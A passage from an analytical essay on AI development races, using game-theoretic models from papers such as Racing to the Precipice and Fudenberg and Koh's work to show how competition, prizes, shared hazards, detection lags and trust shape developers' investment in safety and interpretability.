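The factors are high trust (a higher *p*), shared upside (a higher *a*), low exposure (a higher *b*), low advantage (a lower *c*) and shared downside (a lower *d*). In an assurance game, the condition becomes *p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*d* − *b*) + (*a* − *c*)]. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. Raising *a* from 3 to 4, cutting *c* from 2 to 1, raising *b* from 0 to 0.5 or cutting *d* from 1 to 0.5 would each lower it to one third.

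Trust is difficult to build around interpretability because most of the work happens inside a company. A rival can read published research and system cards, but these rarely establish that a bad result would have stopped a release. Developers can also use the same tool with very different degrees of thoroughness, which makes it harder to distinguish adopting it from skipping it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their two-option model has this kind of problem. They also point out that a developer that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and that distrust reinforces itself in the same way.

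How much developers gain when they all adopt interpretability tools depends on how well the tools work. If all developers could reliably find hidden objectives in their models, they would all be less likely to suffer an accident that turned the public against the industry. They can also save money by building on each other's methods, as Google DeepMind did with Anthropic's probe design. But an audit that misses most serious flaws brings little benefit even if every developer performs it, so better tools would make cooperation more likely as well as improve the audits.

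The risk of falling behind competitors by adopting an interpretability measure alone varies greatly between measures. A developer risks very little by adding a probe that takes little compute. But if it rejects a more capable architecture because the model would reason in numbers instead of readable text, it could stay behind until it trains another model. Developers should therefore find it easier to start cooperating on probes than on design choices.

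A developer gains most from skipping safety measures when the leading developers are close together, since a few weeks can then change who is ahead. Fines, liability or lost customers would reduce that gain. Even without such penalties, a developer may gain less from skipping interpretability, because it loses any help interpretability would give engineers in finding faults.

Fear of a shared disaster may not make developers more likely to adopt interpretability. If they believe that skipping it will lead to a disaster, *d* falls, which favors adoption, but *b* falls too. An audit examines only a developer's own model, so a careful developer may still suffer from a disaster caused by a rival's unaudited model. If *b* and *d* both drop by 0.5, the threshold stays at one half. The fear helps more if a developer expects its own model to cause a disaster when it alone skips, since that lowers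 *c*.

### The argument that competition erodes safety

The reasoning of Askell and colleagues can be set out in steps:

1. Safety measures use time, money or capability that a developer could have used to move faster.
2. Moving faster than rivals is valuable.
3. Customers, courts and regulators do not fully compensate a developer for the cost of safety measures.
4. A developer with close rivals therefore invests less in safety than it would without them.
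5. When one developer cuts its safety work, its rivals expect to fall behind and cut theirs.
6. The developers would all prefer everyone to keep to a higher standard.
7. Competition therefore leaves them with less safety than they themselves want, and none can fix this alone.

Safety work can help a developer move faster and still put it at a competitive disadvantage, if spending the same resources on something else would help more.

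The value of speed is more doubtful. Askell and colleagues concede that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the law is clearer. Some of the business research they cite finds that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They therefore say their paper analyzes more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. Even then, a leader far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a rival close behind.

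This is a collective action problem because the developers would prefer a higher standard. If they were content with little safety while the public bore the harm, helping them cooperate would achieve nothing. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition that would require companies to invest in measures against misuse, which is some evidence that companies can prefer a higher standard. A company that wants safeguards but fears paying for them alone would do this, though a large company might also favour rules that smaller competitors struggle to afford.

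### Can safety win customers?

If customers prefer safer products and can recognise them, a careful developer earns more and competition improves safety. In the prisoner's dilemma above, skipping is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so extra revenue worth more than 1 to a developer that adopts would make adoption the better choice. Damage to a careless developer's reputation could have the same effect. This mechanism is common in product safety, and nothing about AI rules it out.

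Askell and colleagues reply that customers usually cannot judge how safe a complex AI system is. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor strategy if a failure could be catastrophic. Customers also pay mainly for their own protection, but many of the people an AI system could harm never bought it. The objection is therefore strongest for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting their files, and weakest for rare disasters that mostly hurt others. Interpretability could make safety easier to judge, since customers lack information partly because neural networks are opaque. But customers would need a way to check the findings a developer reported.

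Companies may also care about more than profit. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume complete selfishness, and that assuming 95% selfishness would change the outcome. In the audit example, when the rival went ahead, auditing would leave the developer $12 million worse off but prevent $380 million in expected harm to others. If the developer counted that harm at just 5% of its value, it would add $19 million to the benefits, which is enough to justify the audit.

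The effect would be much weaker if the developer cared only about its rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, adopting would be worthwhile only if the developer valued the rival's payoff at more than a third of its own. Concern for the public is also harder to sustain if investors or customers move to a less scrupulous competitor, which is the pressure in a multipolar trap.

### Can talk of a race create one?

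Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could itself be dangerous. Askell and colleagues similarly worry that their own method of treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

The assurance game shows how this could happen. A developer that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of adopting expects 1.8 from adopting and 1.6 from skipping, so it adopts. If constant talk of a race lowers its estimate to 40% while the payoffs stay the same, it expects 1.2 from adopting and 1.4 from skipping, so it skips. Such talk could also change the payoffs. If a government becomes convinced that second place means defeat, it may reward the fastest developer so generously that skipping while the rival adopts yields 4 instead of 2, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

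One reply is that the rewards for being first exist however people describe the competition. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers would skip safety measures even if nobody mentioned a race, and they can hardly agree on a remedy without discussing the problem. This is a good reason to describe competition accurately, but not to exaggerate it. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do, and discouraging an unwarranted focus on relative gains. If rivals would in fact slow down together, saying that they never will makes cooperation less likely. At Davos, Amodei encouraged pessimism about an agreement with China and optimism about one with Hassabis, and either expectation could affect what developers do.

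## How competition lowers safety in formal models

The payoff tables above gave each developer two options, adopting a safety measure or skipping it. A real developer can audit a model for two weeks or for ten, and the time it can spare depends on how close its rivals are. Several researchers have built models in which developers choose an amount of safety, or a speed, and worked out which choices the developers settle on. Researchers can use these models to identify which features of competition reduce safety, but not to measure how dangerous the actual competition is, because nobody knows the right values for the inputs.

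### Why a narrow lead leaves little safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several developers racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a developer down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference because only the winner's AI gets built.

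A developer's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the developer's "enmity". At *e* = 0 the developer doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would earn nothing in second place could have a high *e* without being hostile to its rivals.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from overtaking is therefore just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays when

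*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. This is the most safety it can adopt without losing the race, and choosing less would add risk without improving its chance of winning.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from staying behind and slightly less than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.5, the runner-up would expect 0.25 from staying behind and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would overtake. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The runner-up then expects nothing from staying behind, so it would overtake if that left it any chance of success.

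In this model, the winner's safety depends on how far behind the runner-up is, even though the runner-up never builds anything. A leader whose advantage is at least as large as the enmity does not need to give up any safety.

### More competitors, and more knowledge about them

To compare races of different sizes, Armstrong and colleagues drew each developer's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race and skipping precautions helps little.

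The reason extra rivals reduce safety is clearest when no developer knows any capabilities, including its own. Each of the *n* developers then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *es*, so the expected gain is *es*ε/µ. The cut also makes the developer's own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*, since the added danger matters only if it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). As the number of rivals grows, each developer is less likely to be the one whose AI gets built, so it has less reason to make that AI safe.

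The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and an enmity of 1:

| What developers know about capabilities | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More developers usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each developer knows only its own capability. In that case, weak developers take most of the risks, and they are less likely to win when there are more competitors. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two developers to about 1.3% with five.

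Knowledge also increases the danger in this example. Armstrong and colleagues found that total ignorance was always the safest case, but the order of the other two cases can change. When µ and enmity are both low, the race is safer if everyone knows everyone's capability than if each developer knows only its own.

The effect of knowing rivals' capabilities also depends on how much luck there is in research. In the original 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modelled two states developing a dangerous military technology and let the weaker side win sometimes. They found that public knowledge of capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Public knowledge was more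 dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads nearly always decided the race. The 2013 result is therefore not a general argument for secrecy. It also covers only knowledge of how capable rivals are, not how careful they are.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers have a fixed capability and can trade safety for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models companies that divide scarce resources between safety and speed while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In this model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

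A simplified example, not taken from the paper, shows how competition rewards speed. Suppose a company's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total speed. A company with no rivals will be first anyway, so it gains nothing by going faster. If one of two equal companies becomes 1% faster, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5% of its previous value. With five equal companies, the same increase in speed raises that chance by about 0.8% of its previous value, because rivals account for a larger share of the total speed.

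The result depends on several assumptions. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, the model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that AGI could be catastrophic. It also assumes that resources spent on speed cannot improve safety, and that total resources are fixed, so a new entrant takes resources from existing companies rather than bringing its own.

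When there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe is worth −100 to each of two companies and winning is worth 80. If both race, there is a 40% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise each is equally likely to win, so each expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 80 − 0.4 × 100 = −16. If only one races, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, and the company that stays out expects −30. Each company is therefore better off racing if the other races, although both would prefer that nobody built AGI.

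Whether extra money makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on the same threshold. More resources per company always make AGI arrive sooner. In a market with few companies, they can also make it safer, because each company spends part of the money on safety, but in a crowded market they make it more dangerous. A subsidy for developers could therefore improve safety in one market and reduce it in another.

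*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about how the number of competitors affects safety. In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI a stronger competitor, and the loosest restrictions chosen by any developer determine the chance of a catastrophe. Being more careful than a rival therefore loses market share without making anyone safer, so all developers end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the preferences of the most reckless one. Two competitors are more dangerous than one, but adding more reduces the recklessness.

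The simplified contest shows how this can happen. A 1% increase in speed adds about 0.25 percentage points to a company's chance of winning when there are two companies, but only 0.16 points when there are five. A company that fears a catastrophe much more than it wants the prize weighs this shrinking gain against a loss that stays the same size. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two competitors are worse than three only if the most reckless one values winning less than it fears the catastrophe. If it values winning more, a third competitor makes the race more dangerous. The models all imply that having a rival is more dangerous than having none, but they don't support a general rule that every additional rival increases the danger.

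### The prize and the shared hazard

A developer may hurry because it wants to win, or because others bear most of the danger it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) built a model that separates these reasons. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

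Gan models the danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. This rate rises with the AI's capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spends more months at that level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra time, so delay makes the takeoff period safer. Gan calls the hazard removed by one more month of delay the "value of a month".

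In Gan's model, a catastrophe caused by any of the three developers destroys what all three have at stake. Each developer therefore considers only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The developers also compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If all three arrived a year earlier, nobody's odds would change, so in this contest a developer can gain only what its rivals lose.

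We can combine these forces into a condition for accepting another month of delay. A month costs each developer 0.25% of its expected payoff because the reward comes later. If one developer slows down alone, it loses a further 2.5% through worse odds of the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Since it counts only a third of the hazard it removes, it accepts the month only if the month removes at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, in hazard. Under a common rule that slows all three together, nobody's odds change and the developers count the whole hazard, so 0.25% is enough. In general, a racing developer stops slowing down when the value of a month, *V*, has fallen to

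*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving earlier improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake.

Gan then solved the model with both forces, with one and with neither. The 37-month figure in the table comes from his formula for arrival dates.

| Forces at work | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
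|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether we remove the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as though every private benefit of speed, including better odds of the prize, were three times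 as large.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would put half of their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest looks powerful partly because he fitted it to a speed he had already chosen. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the contest's average share falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10%, but he argues that estimates should be higher when they assume a full-speed takeoff.

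The common rule is also extreme, because at 0.06%, capability research almost stops. The rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and ignores what the public gains or loses. If a rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. The direction of the results is more credible than their size.

### What happens when only one thing changes

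Gan also tested what one careful developer can achieve alone. If one of the three developers adopts the 0.06% share, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. The developers in this model choose their speeds only once. Restraint can matter more in models where developers observe and respond to each other.

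Raising safety spending without limiting speed is also less effective than it first appears. If every developer has to give 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%, the racing developers put all of the remaining 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects the race to continue under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but no speed limit.

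Gan considers an idealised form of open publication in which every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's research also moves all of them forward together, so each weighs the total hazard against the total time saved. With both reasons to rush gone, the developers slow down to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone imposing it. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes late, that developers keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can also read the findings.

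This result seems to conflict with *Racing to the Precipice*. If publication made all developers in that paper's model equally capable, the leader would have no advantage and its safety would be zero. The results differ because those developers can still get ahead by dropping precautions, whereas developers in Gan's model cannot get ahead at all. Publishing capability findings would probably make developers safer only if it removed nearly every way of gaining a lead. If it only narrowed the gap in capability, it could make the race more dangerous.

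### Dropping the shared assumptions

These models have three assumptions in common: the winner gets a prize that the others don't, safety costs speed, and a disaster harms everyone.

Most of the pressure to cut safety disappears when there is no prize. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an enmity of zero leads to full safety, and in Gan's, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%. This is still higher than the 6% under the common rule because each developer ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds.

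Sharing the prize has a smaller effect in the same direction. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by developers to donate part of any extremely large profits. Suppose the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 1, and each developer pledges half of its profits to causes that all of them value half as much as their own profits. The paper's formula gives an effective enmity of 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or two thirds, which raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 70%. The argument that competitive pressure is strong therefore depends heavily on how much more the winner earns than the runner-up.

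How much safety measures slow a developer down matters just as much. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a full set of precautions always lowers a developer's score by one point. We can vary this reduction by writing the score as *c* − *ts*, where *t* represents the safety tax. The runner-up then has to choose a safety level below *s* − Δ/*t* to overtake, and the leader chooses *s* = Δ/(*te*). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80% if *t* = 1, 60% if *t* = 0.5 and zero if *t* is 0.2 or less. In this model, a measure that leaves a developer's score unchanged or raises it is always worth adopting, however many rivals there are.

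Even if safety work took few resources, the race in Gan's model would continue, because speed itself is dangerous there. Gan fixed the amount developers put into safety because computing power used for customers earns them nothing in the model, so they would otherwise have moved it into safety research. His results therefore explain why developers might go too fast, but not why they might put too little into safety. The results also depend on safety knowledge growing over time. If it didn't, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone.

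If a disaster harms only the developer that causes it, the race becomes safer. Suppose the runner-up gets its 1 − *e* whether the leader succeeds or fails. With an enmity of 0.5, it gets 0.5 by staying behind and *s* − 0.2 by overtaking, so the leader can choose a safety of 0.7 instead of 0.4 without being overtaken. With an enmity of 1, nothing changes, because staying behind is still worth nothing. If the public bore most of the harm, the externality described earlier would lead developers to take more risks even without a rival.

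*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the size of a disaster that would harm everyone has no effect on when developers deploy. The risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of that decision. This makes sense if a developer expects the same risk whether it or its rival deploys first. In Gan's model, by contrast, slowing down removes some of the hazard, so the danger does restrain developers, but not enough.

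Some AI failures affect only some people and can be reversed. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can release a product immediately or test it first and release it later, and can withdraw it if it proves unsafe on the market. A large first-mover advantage can still cause a race to the bottom, especially if the two products are so similar that they are likely to share the same faults. But if testing is imprecise, competition can instead delay releases, because a company may wait for its rival to discover the problems. Fewer products then come out early than would be best for the two companies together.

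### From safety spending to interpretability

All of these models treat safety as a quantity, *s*, that directly lowers the chance of disaster. Interpretability lowers that chance only if its findings change training or release decisions, so a developer could double its interpretability budget without changing *s*. Results about safety spending therefore apply to interpretability only to the extent that its findings change those decisions.

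The formula with an adjustable tax supports the earlier contrast between long audits, which have a high *t*, and probes with a *t* near zero. If developers neglected those probes too, we would need an explanation other than competition.

Gan's model offers the closest comparison for better interpretability research. He varied how much safety knowledge each month of work produces. If it produces 25% more, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. Racing developers instead increase their research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. If safety research is twice as productive, the chance falls to 44%, compared with 32% if developers kept the same speed. In these cases the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit, so better tools still make everyone considerably safer. The calculation leaves out that interpretability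 could also help developers build more capable models, which would reduce the benefit further.

Interpretability could also improve testing before release. Choi and colleagues found that a race to the bottom does not become steadily less likely as tests become more accurate. Accurate tests make waiting more attractive for the two companies together, because they can find out whether the product is safe without releasing it. But each company may still release early to avoid losing customers to the other. When tests are more informative than watching a rival's product in use, a rival's early release gives a company more reason to release early itself, which the researchers describe as a fear of missing out. With better interpretability, a developer would know more about the risk it was taking, but it might still take that risk if the first-mover advantage were large enough.

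## When competitors restrain themselves: visibility, delay and trust

In most of the models above, developers make one choice and cannot react to each other. In practice, when a developer holds back a model, its rival may notice and either do the same or pull ahead. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote two papers in 2026 about competitors that watch each other over time. They found that firms interested only in profit can sometimes restrain themselves without a regulator, as long as each learns soon enough what the other is doing.

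### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment, from speed 0 (a pause) to speed 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit of capability is a year's work at full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, both firms face a yearly hazard rate λ of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

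In this model, a firm's profits rise by α for each unit of its own capability and fall by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's, so both firms earn more if they advance together. They can do this safely by pacing, or deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. A firm at the threshold paces by developing at speed *g*.

Suppose both firms start level at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. If both pace forever, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year. Let *r* be the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values profit for each year it has to wait. The value of pacing to each firm, in years of current profit, is

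1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow at the full rate of α − β. But the firms may not survive to collect those profits, so the hazard works like extra discounting, and racing is worth

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right side is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing instead of pacing. With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05, so both firms prefer joint pacing if the hazard is above 5% a year.

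This preference alone does not make pacing an equilibrium. Take the invented values α = 0.2, β = 0.1, *r* = 0.2 and λ = 0.06, and suppose that each firm had to choose one speed and keep it forever. One firm's payoffs would be:

| Firm's choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 6.67 | 3.85 |
| Race | 9.09 | 6.25 |

These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms race and get 6.25 each instead of 6.67.

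Pacing becomes possible when firms can see and respond to each other's moves. If a firm speeds up and its rival immediately races too, the first firm gets 6.25 instead of 9.09, and 6.25 is less than it had from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain joint pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, provided the hazard is not too high and pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. The threat is credible because, at that level of hazard, racing is the best response to a rival that races.

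### When pacing can last

If the hazard is below the cutoff of (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing permanently, because each can guarantee itself more by racing. In the example, both would race if the hazard were 4% a year. Both firms are content with this outcome, but the public may not be, since the firms in this model ignore harm to others.

When the hazard is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, or 5% and 10% in the example, joint racing and joint pacing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game described earlier. Above (1 − *g*)α, joint pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not. This upper cutoff is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone, so when the hazard exceeds it, a firm with a lead gains by staying at the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows.

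Expectations about a rival's behavior matter most in the middle range. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader at the threshold decides whether to slow down while its rival catches up. If the leader expects both to pace once they are level, it slows. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races at once, because racing gives it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would get by slowing.

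Pacing also depends on starting in time. A leader slightly above the threshold may pause until safety work catches up, but one far above it keeps racing. In this model, a capable system remains dangerous during a pause, so a leader that waits a long time gives up growth without quickly making the system safe.

Faster safety progress favours pacing, but does not always remove the racing outcome. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two cutoffs in the example from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%, so a hazard of 6% now rules out permanent racing. The result changes if the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. When safety work nearly keeps up with full-speed development, racing firms move away from the threshold very slowly and face little danger for a long time. Faster safety progress therefore reduces both the extra profit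 from racing and its risk.

If each unit of distance adds κ to the hazard, racing remains an equilibrium at every *g* below 1 as long as κ is at most α(*r* − α + β), which is 0.02 with the values above. Pacing can also be an equilibrium when κ is above about 0.01 and *g* is close to 1. Better safety research can therefore leave firms with the same problem of expectations, especially if going slightly past the threshold adds only a slight risk.

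### How long a breach can stay hidden

Rivals often cannot see a developer's newest model until its release. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between a model's development and its deployment. Before deployment, the rival cannot see the model, and the model produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* and keeps it even if its rival then races too.

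In the example with a hazard of 6%, breaking the restraint is worth 6.25 if the rival can respond at once, about 6.55 if the lag is one year and 6.81 if it is two. Pacing is worth 6.67, so it can last only if the lag is shorter than about 1.4 years. At a hazard of 8%, it can last with a lag of 5.6 years, and at 10% or more it can last with any lag. The inputs are invented, so the exact lengths mean little, but the example shows why pacing can last despite longer lags when the technology is more dangerous.

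Short lags do not guarantee pacing. Under the looser definition of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use for this version, joint racing remains possible whatever the lag. If two evenly matched firms expect each other to race, a firm that slows down alone loses profits without reducing the danger. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer, could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before deployment. Pacing would still require firms to expect each other to use that information to keep pacing.

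A delay in detecting breaches that is acceptable at the start of a pause can become too long later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop developing AI while their stocks of computing power keep growing. In its illustrative scenario, a country that is six months behind when the pause begins would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it broke the pause immediately, but only 5.7 months if it did so after two years. Monitoring that takes eight months to discover a breach would therefore leave four months to respond at first, but none after two years. The model covers countries, but two companies that kept buying chips while holding back training would face a similar problem.

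### When both firms have to stop

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that develop at full speed until each decides to stop permanently. Only further development creates a hazard, so the danger ends once both have stopped. They continue to earn money from the technology they already have.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither firm develops beyond a certain level of technology in any equilibrium. At that level, the extra profit growth from continuing no longer exceeds the hazard, even if the rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too rather than continue alone, so neither has to fear that the other will pull ahead.

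Firms that see each other's decisions perfectly can still continue for longer than a monopolist would. In one of the paper's examples, we calculate from its formulas that a firm whose rival never left the starting point would stop after about 1.9 units of time. Two competing firms stop no later than 3.5, and in one equilibrium both continue until then. Seeing each other's decisions prevents an endless race but leaves much of the extra risk from competition.

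A firm that stops first takes a greater risk when its rival detects the stop only after a delay. The rival keeps improving until it notices, and meanwhile the first firm's profits shrink and the danger continues. If detection is too slow, no firm gains by stopping first against a rival that races until it sees a stop. Racing until disaster is then an equilibrium, although there may be others in which both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, provided that the competitive losses and the hazard stay within certain bounds. But each firm would rather stop second, so they may continue past the level at which they would have stopped with perfect visibility. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection becomes faster.

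In the paper's numerical example, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium once the average detection delay is shorter than 15 units of time. The threshold is this long, even though the chance of disaster during one unit of racing is 63%, because stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever only 1.18. Even a small chance of a timely response therefore makes stopping attractive. Lowering the hazard rate from 1 to 0.6 reduces the maximum delay to 7.

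### Trust and the temptation to wait for proof

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. *Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that fear their rival may be a type that never stops. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a firm that stops is too likely to find that its rival doesn't follow. When trust is intermediate, rational firms can stop together on a known date, but they may also race forever, since neither is willing to stop first. When trust is high, a firm is better off stopping first if its rival would otherwise be very likely to keep racing, so an endless race is no longer a certainty in any equilibrium.

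Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, but it can also undermine an arrangement to stop together. A firm can secretly continue past the agreed date until it has proof that its rival has stopped. This protects the firm against a rival that never stops, but it prolongs the danger while the firm waits for proof. Faster detection shortens that wait, which makes secretly continuing more attractive.

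The table gives the payoffs in the paper's example when each firm believes there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. The first two options assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date. The last two assume that it waits to stop until it detects that the other firm has stopped.

| Average detection delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
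|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When the average detection delay is 2.5, stopping on the agreed date is slightly better than waiting, so rational firms can stop together. At a delay of 1.25, waiting is better than stopping on the agreed date, and stopping first is still worse than racing forever, so nobody stops. A firm gains by stopping first only when the average delay falls below about 0.56. Between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though slower detection would have allowed the firms to stop.

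At this level of trust, the danger would remain even with instant detection. The paper's upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever would then be about 30%.

In this example, faster detection backfires only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. At higher trust, as detection gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the point where waiting for proof destroys the joint arrangement. The range depends on the stakes. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas put it between about 34% and 42%, a level of trust that two suspicious competitors could plausibly have. Partial improvements in monitoring can therefore backfire when trust is weak. This is no reason to prefer slow detection in general, especially since sufficiently fast detection makes stopping first worthwhile.

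### Visible capability and visible conduct

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that developers can take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, but Fudenberg and Koh study a different kind of knowledge, which is whether a rival is holding back. They also point out that the older model describes a single choice, so developers in it cannot observe a rival's restraint and respond to it.

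A developer that can choose its safety level only once has a reason to take fewer precautions if it learns that its rival is just two months behind. Learning that the rival has kept to an agreed pace for a year gives a developer less reason to speed up. If a developer learned both things at once, the effect on safety would depend on whether it could still respond if the rival broke the agreement.

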